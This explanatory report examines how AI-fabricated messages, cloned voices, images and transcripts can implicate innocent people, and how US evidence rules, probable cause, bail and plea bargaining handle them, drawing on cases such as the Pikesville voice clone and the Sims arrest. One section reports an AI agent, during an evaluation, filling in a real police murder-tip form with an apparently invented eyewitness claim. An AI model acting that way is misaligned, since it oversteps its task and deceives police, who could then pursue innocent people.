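# Fabricated AI evidence and the courts: how it can implicate innocent people and what protects them

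## What fabricated AI evidence is, and how courts decide what to believe

Fabricated AI evidence is material that someone makes or alters with generative AI (software that produces new text, images, sound or video) and then passes off as a genuine record. Typical examples are a thread of text messages that the supposed sender never wrote, a voicemail that imitates someone's voice, or a photograph of an event that did not happen. Such items are usually called deepfakes. In ordinary speech the word tends to mean a video with a swapped face, but lawyers also use it for fake screenshots, fake transcripts, and real recordings into which someone has inserted even one false sentence.

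Courts dealt with forged letters and doctored photographs long before AI. But convincing fakes have become easier to make and harder to detect, according to *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, a short guide for trial judges from the National Center for State Courts. An angry former partner with a phone can now make one with very little skill, and the person accused has to answer an item that looks just like the evidence courts accept every day.

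### Fakes, faulty output and mistaken identity

American legal writing on the subject usually separates acknowledged from unacknowledged AI evidence. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) treats the two as different problems for a trial judge. Evidence is acknowledged when a party presents it as the product of an AI system, such as an automatic transcript, an enhanced photograph or, in an example from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, a video reconstruction of an accident. It is unacknowledged when a party presents it as an ordinary record and does not disclose the AI, or does not know about it. The category therefore depends on what the party tells the court. For example, AI-sharpened security footage is acknowledged evidence if the party discloses the sharpening, but something close to a deepfake if the party offers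 it as the camera's original.

Output that is acknowledged to be AI-generated can be badly wrong without anybody lying. Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), written for the body that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, describes the worry as unreliability hidden inside a program, where the other side cannot easily find it and cannot cross-examine it. The legal question is reliability, whereas with a deepfake it is authenticity. A transcript may be authentic, in that the software did produce it from the recording, and still have "can" where the speaker said "can't".

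Police reports written with AI raise the same problem. Lauer (2025) reported that a federal judge, Sara Ellis, had criticised immigration agents in the Chicago area for using AI to write use-of-force reports, because of the risk of inaccuracies. Her criticism appeared in a footnote to a 223-page opinion. An inaccurate report could hurt an accused person as much as a forgery could, but the defence would challenge it by examining the system and what the agents typed into it rather than by looking for a forger.

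A false facial recognition match is different again. Police run a genuine image of a suspect through software, which returns the wrong person. Furman's committee treats facial recognition as acknowledged AI output, which is technically correct, but the mistake concerns who is in the picture, not whether the picture is real. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. These arrests don't involve fabricated evidence, but they have produced some of the few court rulings on how far police may rely on a software match.

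### From accusation to sentence

A US criminal case usually starts with a report to the police or an investigation. If investigators think they have enough evidence, they arrest the suspect, with or without a warrant from a judge. In the federal system, an investigator who makes an arrest without an indictment sets out the allegation in a criminal complaint, according to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's public information service. ("Complaint" can also mean a victim's report to the police.) The suspect goes before a judge, typically within hours.

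A judge then decides on bail, meaning whether the accused goes home until trial and on what conditions. Federal law favours release without a deposit of money unless the judge finds that the accused might flee or endanger someone. Even then, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that will work, though the law presumes detention for some serious charges.

For most serious federal charges, prosecutors also need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must agree. Only prosecutors present evidence, and neither the accused nor a defence lawyer is in the room to dispute it, even though the accused may be the only person who knows that a message is fake.

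The defendant next pleads guilty or not guilty at a hearing called the arraignment, and may change a plea of not guilty later. A guilty plea leads to sentencing. Otherwise the case goes to trial, and the defendant is sentenced only if convicted. Nearly 90 percent of federal cases end in a guilty plea, many under a bargain in which prosecutors drop some charges or recommend a lighter sentence. Prosecutors often require the defendant to give up the right to appeal as part of the deal.

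So most convicted defendants never put disputed evidence before a jury. Trial rules still matter to them, because a lawyer's advice on whether to accept a plea bargain depends partly on what evidence a jury would probably see. But the lawyer can only predict this, and a frightened client may not want to risk a trial on a prediction.

State courts handle most American prosecutions and follow the same general steps, with local differences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process*, each state has its own rules of criminal procedure, and not every state requires a grand jury.

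### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

At a jury trial, the judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may see or hear a piece of evidence. The jury decides weight, which is how much the evidence should count, if at all. In a bench trial, which has no jury, the judge decides both.

The party offering an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party resisting it is the opponent. The prosecution and the defense can each take either role. For example, prosecutors are the proponents of threatening texts they say the defendant sent, and the defendant is the proponent of a phone video that shows him in another city that evening.

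To get an item admitted, the party offering it has to show that it is relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that party also has to authenticate the item, meaning show that it is what they say it is. Other rules may still keep the item out, such as the hearsay rule, which excludes many statements made outside court.

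The judge decides the facts behind most questions of admissibility. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the party offering the evidence must persuade the judge that those facts are more likely true than not. The standard for authenticity is lower. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, and the jurors then decide whether it is.

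The reason is that a threatening text counts against the defendant only if the defendant sent it, and jurors who conclude that someone else wrote it should set it aside. It seems fair to assume they will do so with a disputed signature, but that assumption is probably less safe with a cloned voice they have heard making the threat.

A judge who admits an item is therefore not finding that it is genuine. Courts have trouble separating the judge's questions from the jury's. Furman recounts that many courts treated the reliability requirements for expert testimony as questions of weight, and so left jurors to sort out problems that judges should have settled. A 2023 amendment wrote the judge's standard into the rule on expert testimony. In May 2026 the committee recommended publishing a similar amendment on admissibility in general for public comment. It would apply "unless otherwise provided"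 elsewhere in the rules, and Rule 901 provides otherwise, so the lighter test for authenticity would remain.

### The standards of proof

Four standards matter at different points in a case.

| Standard | Who applies it, and to what | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Police, judges who issue warrants, and grand juries, to the accusation against a person | A reasonable ground for believing the person guilty |
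| Low threshold ("sufficient to support a finding") | The trial judge, to the authenticity of an item | A reasonable jury could find the item genuine |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The judge, to most other questions of admissibility; the judge or jury, to most civil claims | The fact is more likely true than not |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | The jury, or the judge in a bench trial, to the criminal charge | No reasonable doubt about any element of the crime |

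Courts assign no official percentage to these four standards except preponderance, where "more likely than not" means over 50 percent. It also makes little sense to ask whether probable cause is higher than the low threshold, because probable cause applies to the case against a person and the low threshold applies to a single item of evidence.

In *Maryland v. Pringle*, Chief Justice Rehnquist (2003) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Police had stopped a car with three men in it and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back armrest. None of the men would say whose they were, so the officer arrested all three. The Court upheld the arrest of Pringle, the front-seat passenger, because an officer could reasonably infer that any or all of the men knew about the drugs.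 If exactly one man had been guilty and suspicion had fallen on them equally, each would have had a one in three chance of being guilty. The Court did not reason this way, because it thought a joint enterprise likely, but the case is hard to read as requiring that guilt be more likely than not.

Probable cause also depends on what the officer knew at the time and whether the information was reasonably trustworthy, so an arrest can be lawful even if the person is innocent. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, partly because of a facial recognition match. They held her for 10 hours and later admitted she was the wrong suspect. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reported that a judge called this troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, because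 her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

However, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, says a detective relied only on a face match to identify him as a check fraud suspect. The ruling lets his lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the detective did wrong.

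It is not clear how much the Kentucky ruling would help the victim of a deepfake. A forged message thread usually reaches the police along with a person who says "he sent me this", and officers can treat that person as corroboration. Goldberg's *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry* describes a related weakness in the flexible probable cause standard. It lets courts defer to an officer's own judgment and experience, while police increasingly act on results from other sources, such as drug-sniffing dogs, DNA matching and facial recognition. Screenshots raise the same problem, because the officer reading one has not seen the crime.

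Under the low threshold, the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the evidence authentic, whereas the preponderance standard requires the judge to be persuaded that it probably is. The two are easy to confuse because, under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the low threshold is itself described as whether the jury could reasonably find the fact by a preponderance. Suppose a woman testifies that certain screenshots show messages from the defendant, but the judge thinks she probably forged them. Under the low threshold, the judge should still treat the screenshots as authenticated if a reasonable juror could believe her. If the proponent had to prove authenticity to the judge by a preponderance, the judge would keep them out.

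Prosecutors must prove the charge and each of its elements beyond a reasonable doubt, but they don't have to prove every item of evidence to that standard. Jurors can convict on a mixture of messages, testimony and phone records without being certain of any one of them. If the disputed messages are the whole case, a reasonable doubt about whether they are real is also a reasonable doubt about guilt. If there is other evidence, a fake may only have to remove the doubt that evidence leaves.

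### Accepting a fake and rejecting something real

Courts can make two opposite errors with a disputed item. They can accept a fake, or they can reject something real.

Rejecting real evidence can harm innocent people, just as accepting fakes can. It makes prosecutors' work harder, since guilty people can exploit the existence of deepfakes to deny true recordings (the "liar's dividend"). But innocent people also need genuine evidence, often urgently. Prosecutors dropped the case against Osorio after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. If they had dismissed his proof as something anyone could now generate, he might have stood trial.

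Richard Dillon, the man in the CBS News story, suffered something like both errors at once. He was innocent and told Florida police that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime, but they trusted the face match over his alibi.

Any rule that makes digital evidence harder to admit lets in fewer fakes but excludes more genuine evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 disputed items are fake, and a screening method catches 90 percent of fakes but wrongly rejects 10 percent of genuine items. It keeps out 45 fakes and 95 genuine items. If 500 of the items were fake, the same method would keep out 450 fakes and 50 genuine items. Whether the screening is worthwhile depends heavily on how common fakes are among disputed items and on who is offering the genuine evidence it rejects.

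Nobody has a good figure for how common deepfaked evidence is. Furman cites a Federal Judicial Center survey of federal judges in which only fifteen respondents reported dealing with deepfake issues. This is some evidence that disputes over deepfakes are still rare in federal court. It is much weaker evidence about fakes that nobody challenged, or about state courts, whose judges the survey did not cover.

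Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the article on acknowledged and unacknowledged evidence, told Thomson Reuters that overdone warnings about fakes would make jurors cynical about "all evidence, even legitimate evidence". But she also did not want jurors left without guidance, inspecting exhibits by their own methods. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* warns that a forensic investigation of every contested voicemail, video or screenshot could severely slow the courts and put parties who cannot afford experts at a disadvantage. An innocent defendant without money could be unable both to expose a fake and to prove that their own recording is real.

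## How fake messages, voices and images are used to accuse someone

A fake harms the person it depicts only once someone shows it to people who can act on it, such as the police, an employer or a judge. So the accuser also needs a believable account of how they got it, and that account is often easier to check than the fake itself.

### Messages and screenshots

The simplest fake is a picture of a message thread. The accuser needs the other person's name and a fair idea of how they write, and it helps to know something private that the two might really have discussed. Screenshots persuade mostly because people send them every day, so an officer has no particular reason to distrust one. People were faking them with image editors long before generative AI, but a language model can imitate someone's style over a long conversation, which used to take some talent.

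A screenshot of a message is hard to check because it leaves out the metadata that the phone or app stores with a real message, such as the time and the account that sent it. In *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*, a Florida woman who says her ex-boyfriend faked a text from her (he denies it) complains to LaGrone that "everything was a screenshot." If a message is real, there should be other copies on the second phone, in a backup or in a company's records. Finding none suggests that the message is fake but doesn't prove it, because people delete messages and companies don't keep everything.

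These checks work less well when the messages are real and only the sender is false. Courtney Ireland-Ainsworth, in England, ran fake Instagram accounts and made it look as though a man called Louis Jolly was using them to threaten her. Police arrested Jolly six times. A court later jailed Ireland-Ainsworth for perverting the course of justice, the English offence of interfering with an investigation or prosecution. She did not need AI. The threats arrived through Instagram, so an officer who looked at her phone would have seen genuine messages with genuine metadata. To find out who wrote them, police have to ask the company which email address, phone number and internet connection were behind each account, and an arrest is usually quicker. Repeated threats probably help the accuser too, since each new one looks like proof that the suspect has not stopped.

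American investigators have alleged similar schemes. *Roe charging doc* (2024), a federal complaint filed in Maryland, accuses a man of using false email accounts and phone numbers to create messages and then attributing them to a person he was stalking. It also alleges that he filed false police reports, which led to court cases in Maryland, Washington and New York. An affidavit published by the US Department of Justice (2022) concerns a divorce in which a husband attributed threatening messages to his wife, who denied sending them. The investigator linked the accusation to the husband's hope of winning custody of their children. Both documents describe spoofing, the use of software to make an email or text appear to come from someone else's address or number. These are allegations, not court findings, but spoofing is a real technique and, again, does not require AI.

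### Cloned voices

To clone a voice, the accuser needs a script and a sample of the target's speech. One minute of audio and a $5-a-month tool could be enough in early 2024, according to *Ex athletic director framed principal with AI generated voice, police say* (Griffin and Fenton, 2024). Most people who have left a voicemail or spoken at a recorded meeting have supplied that much audio. Cloned voices are persuasive because people trust their ability to recognise a voice they know, but listeners often miss a good clone. The accuser can also explain an abrupt start and missing context by claiming that the recording was made secretly.

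The best documented case involves Eric Eiswert, then principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore. In December 2023 he began investigating a $1,916 payment authorised by the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Police said the money went to Darien's roommate for coaching girls' soccer, which the roommate had not done. Eiswert had also warned Darien that the school might not renew his contract, according to NPR's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024).

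In January 2024, an audio clip began to spread of a voice like Eiswert's complaining about "ungrateful Black kids" and about Jews in the local community. The speaker named people who seemed to be staff members, and one of the names was Darien's nickname. Real names make a recording sound as if it came from inside the school, and the nickname may have made Darien look like a target instead of a suspect.

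Griffin and Fenton's account of the charging documents shows that distributing the clip took little effort. Three teachers, including Darien, received it by email the night before it went viral. One of the other two told police that she forwarded it to the media, the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and a student who she knew would spread it quickly. (Police had not charged her when they arrested Darien.) A popular Instagram account then posted the clip. Most of the people who passed it on presumably believed it, which would have made them more convincing than people who knew it was fake.

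The school district removed Eiswert from the school while it investigated. Strangers threatened him and his family, and police guarded his home. Angry callers tied up the school's phones, and some teachers feared that someone had hidden recording devices in the building. Eiswert said from the start that the clip was fake, but the only official to suggest that AI was involved was Billy Burke, the head of his union. Police did not arrest Eiswert and no court considered the clip as evidence against him, but his employer could send him home without showing even probable cause.

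Police had to establish both that the clip was fake and who was behind it. To assess its authenticity, they consulted Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, as well as another analyst and the FBI. NPR reported that these experts found the recording suspicious and unlikely to be authentic. *The Baltimore Banner* separately consulted experts, who pointed to a flat tone, an unusually clean background and a lack of consistent breathing sounds. They ran several detection programs, all of which indicated a fake, but said they could not be completely sure. The county's police chief, Robert McCullough, nevertheless told reporters that there was "conclusive evidence", a stronger claim than the experts had made.

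Police connected Darien to the email account that had sent out the recording. Caplin News, based at Florida International University, reported that they traced the email to his grandmother's home in Los Angeles. They also found that he had used the school's network in December and January to look for tools from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The searches would be weak evidence on their own, since many teachers were trying out AI that winter. The email account is much better evidence, and police would have looked for the same kind of link if a human impressionist had made the clip.

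Officers arrested Darien at Baltimore's airport in April 2024, more than three months after the clip appeared. In 2025 he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour, disrupting school operations, and received four months in jail, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. In an Alford plea, the defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt, so Darien was convicted over the clip without confessing to making it. He was not convicted of the original charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness.

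Eiswert sued the school district and Darien. The parties settled on undisclosed terms, The Banner reported, and Eiswert is now principal of another school. Police searching Darien's devices had also found evidence of unrelated sexual crimes against children. Darien pleaded guilty to one federal count, and a judge sentenced him in November 2026 (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*).

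### Images and video

An accuser can fake a picture of an intruder by giving an AI image tool a photograph of their own home and describing the person to add. Most of the resulting image is accurate because it shows the real room and furniture. To implicate a particular person, the accuser also needs pictures of that person, which are often available on social media. A picture persuades because the viewer feels like a witness. But it also ties the accusation to a specific place and time, and other evidence can contradict both.

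In October 2025 Brooke Schinault called the police in St. Petersburg, Florida, and said a stranger had broken into her home. Officers found no sign of a crime, but she showed them a photograph of the man. She then called again and said he had also sexually battered her. According to Fox 13's *St. Pete police say woman faked crime using AI-generated image*, the officers consulted a detective during the second visit, who recognised the image as part of a TikTok trend. In this prank, people use AI to add a homeless man to a picture of their home and send it to relatives to alarm them.

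Police later found the picture in a deleted folder. Schinault had made it with ChatGPT days before the supposed attack, according to charging documents quoted in Marcus's *Woman admits to using AI to create fake rape story*. A more realistic image would not have helped her, because a photograph of an attacker cannot be older than the attack. She told police that she had lied, was dealing with depression and wanted attention. She pleaded no contest to making a false report, accepting conviction without contesting the charge, and received probation and a fine.

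The man in her photograph did not exist, so she had not accused anyone in particular. But police circulate pictures of suspects and sometimes run them through facial recognition software, so an invented face could still lead them to a real person.

The person who calls the police may also have been fooled. In Maryland, the day after Schinault's call, a man reported a home invasion because he believed an AI picture his wife had sent him of an intruder on their couch. About half a dozen police cars went to the house. His wife admitted sending the picture and said it was a prank, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case if she donated $1,000, according to Fox 5 DC's *Maryland woman to donate $1,000 to police after faking home invasion*.

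The Florida police car case is, as far as is known, still only an allegation. On March 24, 2026, a man told a sheriff's deputy in a shop in Lake Mary that people were getting into the deputy's patrol car, and showed him a video of about three seconds that appeared to show two people doing so. The deputy found nothing disturbed, and the shop's surveillance footage showed that nobody had approached the car, according to the Seminole County Sheriff's Office's *Lake Worth Man Arrested After Using AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2026). Officers arrested Alexis Martínez-Arizala in Puerto Rico two weeks later. He faces two felony charges, including fabricating physical evidence, and two misdemeanour charges over false reports.

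The sheriff's office says he seemed to want viral content. WPTV's *Lake Worth Beach man facing charges for using AI video* describes earlier episodes. In one, police body camera footage shows him admitting that he made an AI image of a shopper kissing another woman, which he had shown to the shopper's wife. That admission does not prove anything about the patrol car incident. WPTV also reported that the two people in the patrol car video were Black men. They were probably invented, but a deputy who believed the video might have searched the busy car park for two Black men and could have wrongly suspected any real pair nearby.

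### Invented transcripts and official documents

A transcript of a conversation that never took place is the easiest of these fakes to produce because it is only text, with no voice or shadows to get wrong. The accuser chooses two speakers and a date, and a language model can write plausible dialogue. The transcript persuades because it looks like the work of a neutral typist or program. Genuine automatic transcripts also contain errors, so a reader may blame the software for an odd phrase in a fake one.

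A transcript is supposed to be copied from a recording, so whoever receives one can ask for the recording, and can also check whether the two people could have spoken at the stated time. The accuser can reply that the recording has been lost, or that the document is a note made from memory. Such a note is harder to disprove, but it is no better as evidence than its author's word.

Official documents are more dangerous, because readers tend to assume that a police officer had no reason to invent them. In June 2026, police in Derbyshire, England, announced a criminal investigation into one of their officers for allegedly using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice, as in the Ireland-Ainsworth case. The force had made no arrests and did not name the officer or explain what the material was, according to Police Professional's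 *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England, said it was contacting defence teams and courts in cases that might be affected.

The phrase "evidential material" could cover an invented witness statement or a real one that the officer had a chatbot write up, which would be very different kinds of wrongdoing. A week earlier Alex Murray, who heads a national police centre for AI, had warned that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements with AI because the results were unreliable. Murray knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. According to *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026), an article on the small news site Cedar News, the investigation was still open in October 2026 and the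 *Financial Times* had reported that the force had suspended the officer.

Police can also put false AI output into an official document without meaning to. Police Professional reports that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, generated false references to crowd trouble, which West Midlands Police used to justify a ban on supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The affair contributed to the early retirement of the force's chief constable.

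### Conversations with chatbots

People ask chatbots about things they would not mention to a friend, and prosecutors have begun to take an interest in these conversations. TribLive reports that the indictment in a stalking case near Pittsburgh refers to what ChatGPT told the accused man. The Daily Wire reports that Florida investigators are examining what part ChatGPT played in the murders linked to the University of South Florida, and that the man accused of them is in jail awaiting trial. Neither case shows how often prosecutors get logs from the AI company rather than taking them from a suspect's phone or quoting his public statements.

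A chatbot log can look like a record of someone's intentions. If a defendant asked about poisons a week before a poisoning, a prosecutor would likely show the jury that question. But a novelist or someone watching a crime series might ask the same thing, so even a genuine log needs context.

A fake chatbot log could reach the police as a screenshot or pasted text, with the same weaknesses as a fake message thread. But a text message normally has a human recipient who can produce their own copy, whereas the chatbot company holds the other copy of a chatbot log. To get it, the accused may need a lawyer and a court order, or at least a working login. The log can also be real but written by someone other than the accused. Someone who can open a partner's phone can type questions into the partner's account, and the company's records will then appear to support the accusation.

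How much a company can confirm depends on what records it keeps and for how long. In principle, they can show that an account existed, that a particular conversation took place in it, and when and over which internet connection. That would expose a made-up conversation, but it would not reveal who was typing or whether they meant what they typed. A missing record is ambiguous, because the user may have deleted the conversation, and a model run on someone's own computer may leave no record with any company. The chatbot's replies call for particular caution, because they can include a false claim that the user confessed to something earlier.

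This is mostly a forecast. There seems to be no reported case yet of someone using a fabricated chatbot log to accuse another person.

### A false tip from an AI agent

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as filling in forms on websites. They can send police a false report that no person decided to send. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its assignment was to come up with example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026).

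The form indicated that the sender might have information about one of the murders on the site. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, describes it as an invented eyewitness account. Anderson describes a claim to have information, which is different from accusing a particular person of the killing, although pretending to be a witness is still bad. A tip like this could do much more harm if it named someone and detectives believed it came from a real witness.

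The tip was marked as spam, and police called the delay in telling them about it unacceptable, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, more than eleven weeks after the event. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of unintended behaviour and says the cases identified so far had minimal impact. That assessment is probably fair for this tip, but a spam filter is a weak safeguard. If police had pursued the tip during those weeks, they would have been looking for a witness who did not exist.

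### What AI changes and what it does not

AI has made the biggest difference to voices and video. In 2010, a schoolteacher with a grudge could have forged a letter from the principal, but forging a recording would have taken a gifted mimic or a lot of careful editing. By 2024, he could make one with AI for a few dollars. AI has made less difference to written messages, because people could already fake them without it. Ireland-Ainsworth did so with free accounts and persistence.

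The amount of fake evidence that AI lets one person produce may matter more than how realistic it is. Investigators are usually more confident when several items agree, such as a text, a voicemail and a photograph that all point to the same evening. That agreement is weaker evidence if one person could have made all three in a morning. An AI agent that fills in web forms could also send a great many tips in the time a person takes to write one.

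People fabricate evidence for much the same reasons as they did a century ago, including a disciplinary investigation, a custody fight or a wish for attention. A fake must also still be consistent with other evidence, and the Florida stories were not. Police there relied on a date in a phone and a shop's security camera rather than a deepfake detector. In the Eiswert case, expert analysis helped, but investigators identified a suspect through the email account.

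The law has changed less than the tools for making fakes. Florida already had offences of false reporting and fabricating evidence that apply to lying to the police, and prosecutors have used them. For such cases, former Florida prosecutor Dave Aronberg's statement to WPTV that no criminal laws were "directly on point" for AI deception seems overstated. Existing law covers less when the accuser takes the fake to an employer or the public instead. Darien was convicted of disrupting a school, and a Maryland bill against impersonating people with AI failed in 2025.

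### How often it happens

Nobody knows how often people use AI to fabricate accusations, and the survey of federal judges offers little information about accusations that end at a police station or in a personnel office. St. Petersburg police told Fox 13 that Schinault's was their first AI-related case, and the Derbyshire investigation is believed to be the first of its kind in British criminal justice. This may be because such cases are rare or because police haven't looked for them.

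Databases of AI incidents do not give a reliable count of these cases. The database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes an entry titled *Florida Man Arrested for Using AI Deepfake Video in False Crime Report*, with a summary written by AI. The summary says that the video falsely implicated a deputy, but the deputy was the person the man allegedly tried to fool. Anyone counting cases from such entries would have to read the original sources, and would still miss cases that never reached the news.

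Fakes are hard to count because they are usually discovered only when they fail. If a forged voicemail persuades a frightened defendant to plead guilty, the case will be recorded as an ordinary conviction. Counts can also be too high, because some people who say that a message against them was fake are lying. Publicity about AI probably makes both forgery and false denial more tempting, and counts of either would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the disputed items were real.

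## What a fake can do before trial and at sentencing

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply mainly to trials. Rule 1101(d) exempts grand juries, arrest and search warrants, preliminary hearings, bail decisions, sentencing, and the granting or revoking of probation, among other proceedings, from all but the rules on privilege (such as the one that protects what a client tells a lawyer). At these stages nobody has to authenticate a message under Rule 901. So a screenshot that a judge might later keep from a jury can still put someone in jail, and a defendant who pleads guilty before the judge rules on it never gets that ruling.

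### Decisions made without the rules of evidence

These exemptions exist largely because the decisions are urgent. A judge who has to decide by the evening whether a man goes home can't wait two weeks for a phone company's records. Most of the decisions are also supposed to be provisional, since a trial can later correct mistakes. But most convicted defendants never have a trial, and a trial can't correct mistakes made at sentencing, which comes afterward.

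The table describes federal practice, except for protective orders, which mostly come from state courts.

| Decision | Who decides | What they see | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest or search warrant | A judge | An officer's sworn statement, with the suspect absent | Often the same day, sometimes by phone |
| Indictment | A grand jury | Whatever prosecutors present | Usually within 30 days of an arrest |
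| Bail or detention | A judge | Lawyers' summaries of the evidence and a background report on the accused | At the first appearance, or within about a week |
| Temporary protective order | A judge | The applicant's sworn statement, often with the other person absent | Often the same day |
| Sentence | A judge, in most cases | A probation officer's report, letters, and statements from victims and the defendant | Usually weeks or months after conviction |

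An officer can apply for a warrant by repeating what an accuser said and describing a screenshot, without ever having held the phone it came from. A warrant obtained this way is hard to challenge later. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court let defendants challenge a warrant if the officer who swore the statement lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, but it did not extend this to lies by private informants. If the officer honestly believed a forged message thread, the warrant will probably stand. If police then find drugs while searching the suspect's home for a phone, prosecutors can generally use the drugs as evidence.

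At a federal bail hearing, lawyers often describe their evidence to the judge instead of presenting it. The judge needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than a preponderance, to detain someone as dangerous. A threatening voicemail can easily seem to meet that standard even if it is fake, and a defence lawyer who met the client an hour earlier can do little except deny that it is real.

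A protective order bars a person from approaching or contacting someone else. In Florida, a judge can issue a temporary order against domestic violence on the applicant's sworn statement alone. It lasts up to 15 days, and then both sides can attend a full hearing. States differ on how strictly the evidence rules apply at the full hearing. In Washington state, judges don't have to apply them, except the rules on privileges. This leniency makes sense because many applicants are in danger, have no lawyer, and have no evidence except messages on a phone. A strict authentication test would keep out some forgeries, but it would also leave some people unprotected from real threats.

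An order can also make a later fake more damaging, because sending even a mildly worded text can then be a crime, when without the order it would usually be only unwelcome.

### The Melissa Sims case

LaGrone reported the complaint about screenshots made by Melissa Sims, a nurse from the Naples area of Florida, without naming her. Her case began in November 2024 with an accusation that had nothing to do with AI. According to the Orlando television station WFTV, she had recently ended a relationship and came home to find the house damaged, so she called 911. Her former partner told sheriff's deputies that she had punched, scratched and kicked him. The deputies arrested her for domestic battery, and she left jail under an order not to contact him.

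That order made a second arrest easier. In Florida, wilfully breaking a release condition in a domestic violence case is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. Police who have probable cause can arrest the person without a warrant, and must then hold them until they see a judge, normally within 24 hours. Anyone who could convince an officer that Sims had sent one text could therefore have her locked up overnight.

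Her former partner then reported that she had sent him a text, which WFTV said contained disparaging comments. The authorities arrested her again, and Sims says they saw only a screenshot. She maintains she never sent the message, that he made it with AI, and that phone company records later proved it did not exist. She also says a judge doubted the message because nobody would knowingly send a text that could get them arrested. This is a weak reason, because people break no-contact orders by text fairly often. The phone records would be much better evidence if they covered the kind of message in the screenshot.

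Prosecutors did not pursue the charge over the text. They offered Sims a plea deal on the original battery charge, which she refused, and a jury found her not guilty.

News reports disagree about when and how the second arrest happened. WFTV placed it weeks after the first, and LaGrone a few months after. The AI Incident Database entry for the case, *Incident 1379*, is dated November 23, 2024, which fits the first arrest. *Innocent woman thrown into hellhole Florida jail*, apparently a repost of a tabloid article, links the disputed text to an encounter between the two at a pickleball court on Christmas Day. If that is right, the second arrest came at least a month after the first. The repost also says police came to find her, whereas WFTV reported that they arrested her at a court hearing.

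WFTV reported 24 hours in jail. The database's summary gives two days and attributes both to the alleged breach of the order, but it also quotes the *Naples Press*, a local paper, which reported two nights after two arrests. Most likely, each arrest led to one night in jail, which fits the repost's mention of a single night after the first.

The date the case ended is less certain. WFTV reported that the case took eight months to resolve. *Innocent woman jailed after alleged fake AI texts*, an unsigned summary, states that prosecutors dropped the charge over the text in early 2025 and that the jury acquitted her in December 2025, which would be about thirteen months after her first arrest. The summary is not a strong source, but it is the only one that dates both the dropped charge and the acquittal.

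Nobody has proved that AI was involved. Sims's former partner denies creating the text, according to LaGrone. WFTV reported that investigators found the evidence may have been AI-made, but the rest of its report relies on Sims's account, and other coverage does not repeat the finding. The jury ruled on the battery charge, so its verdict did not settle who wrote the text.

It seems fairly clear that police treated a picture of a message as enough for an arrest, and that any serious check came afterwards. Sims spent a night in jail on an accusation that had not been tested at trial, and the man who made it did not have to explain where the message came from before she was jailed. She now campaigns for safeguards against this.

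### The pressure to plead guilty

Sims refused her plea deal, which is unusual. In recent years, about 97 percent of people sentenced in federal court had pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines. The earlier figure of nearly 90 percent is lower because it counted all federal defendants, including those whose charges prosecutors drop.

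Most of those people are presumably guilty, but an innocent person can also have good reasons to plead guilty. Suppose a woman faces a year in jail if convicted, and prosecutors offer her probation. If her lawyer puts the chance of conviction at 5 percent, going to trial means about 18 days in jail on average. If a forged message raises that chance to 40 percent, the average rises to almost five months. Knowing that she didn't send the message doesn't help her much if she expects the jury to believe that she did.

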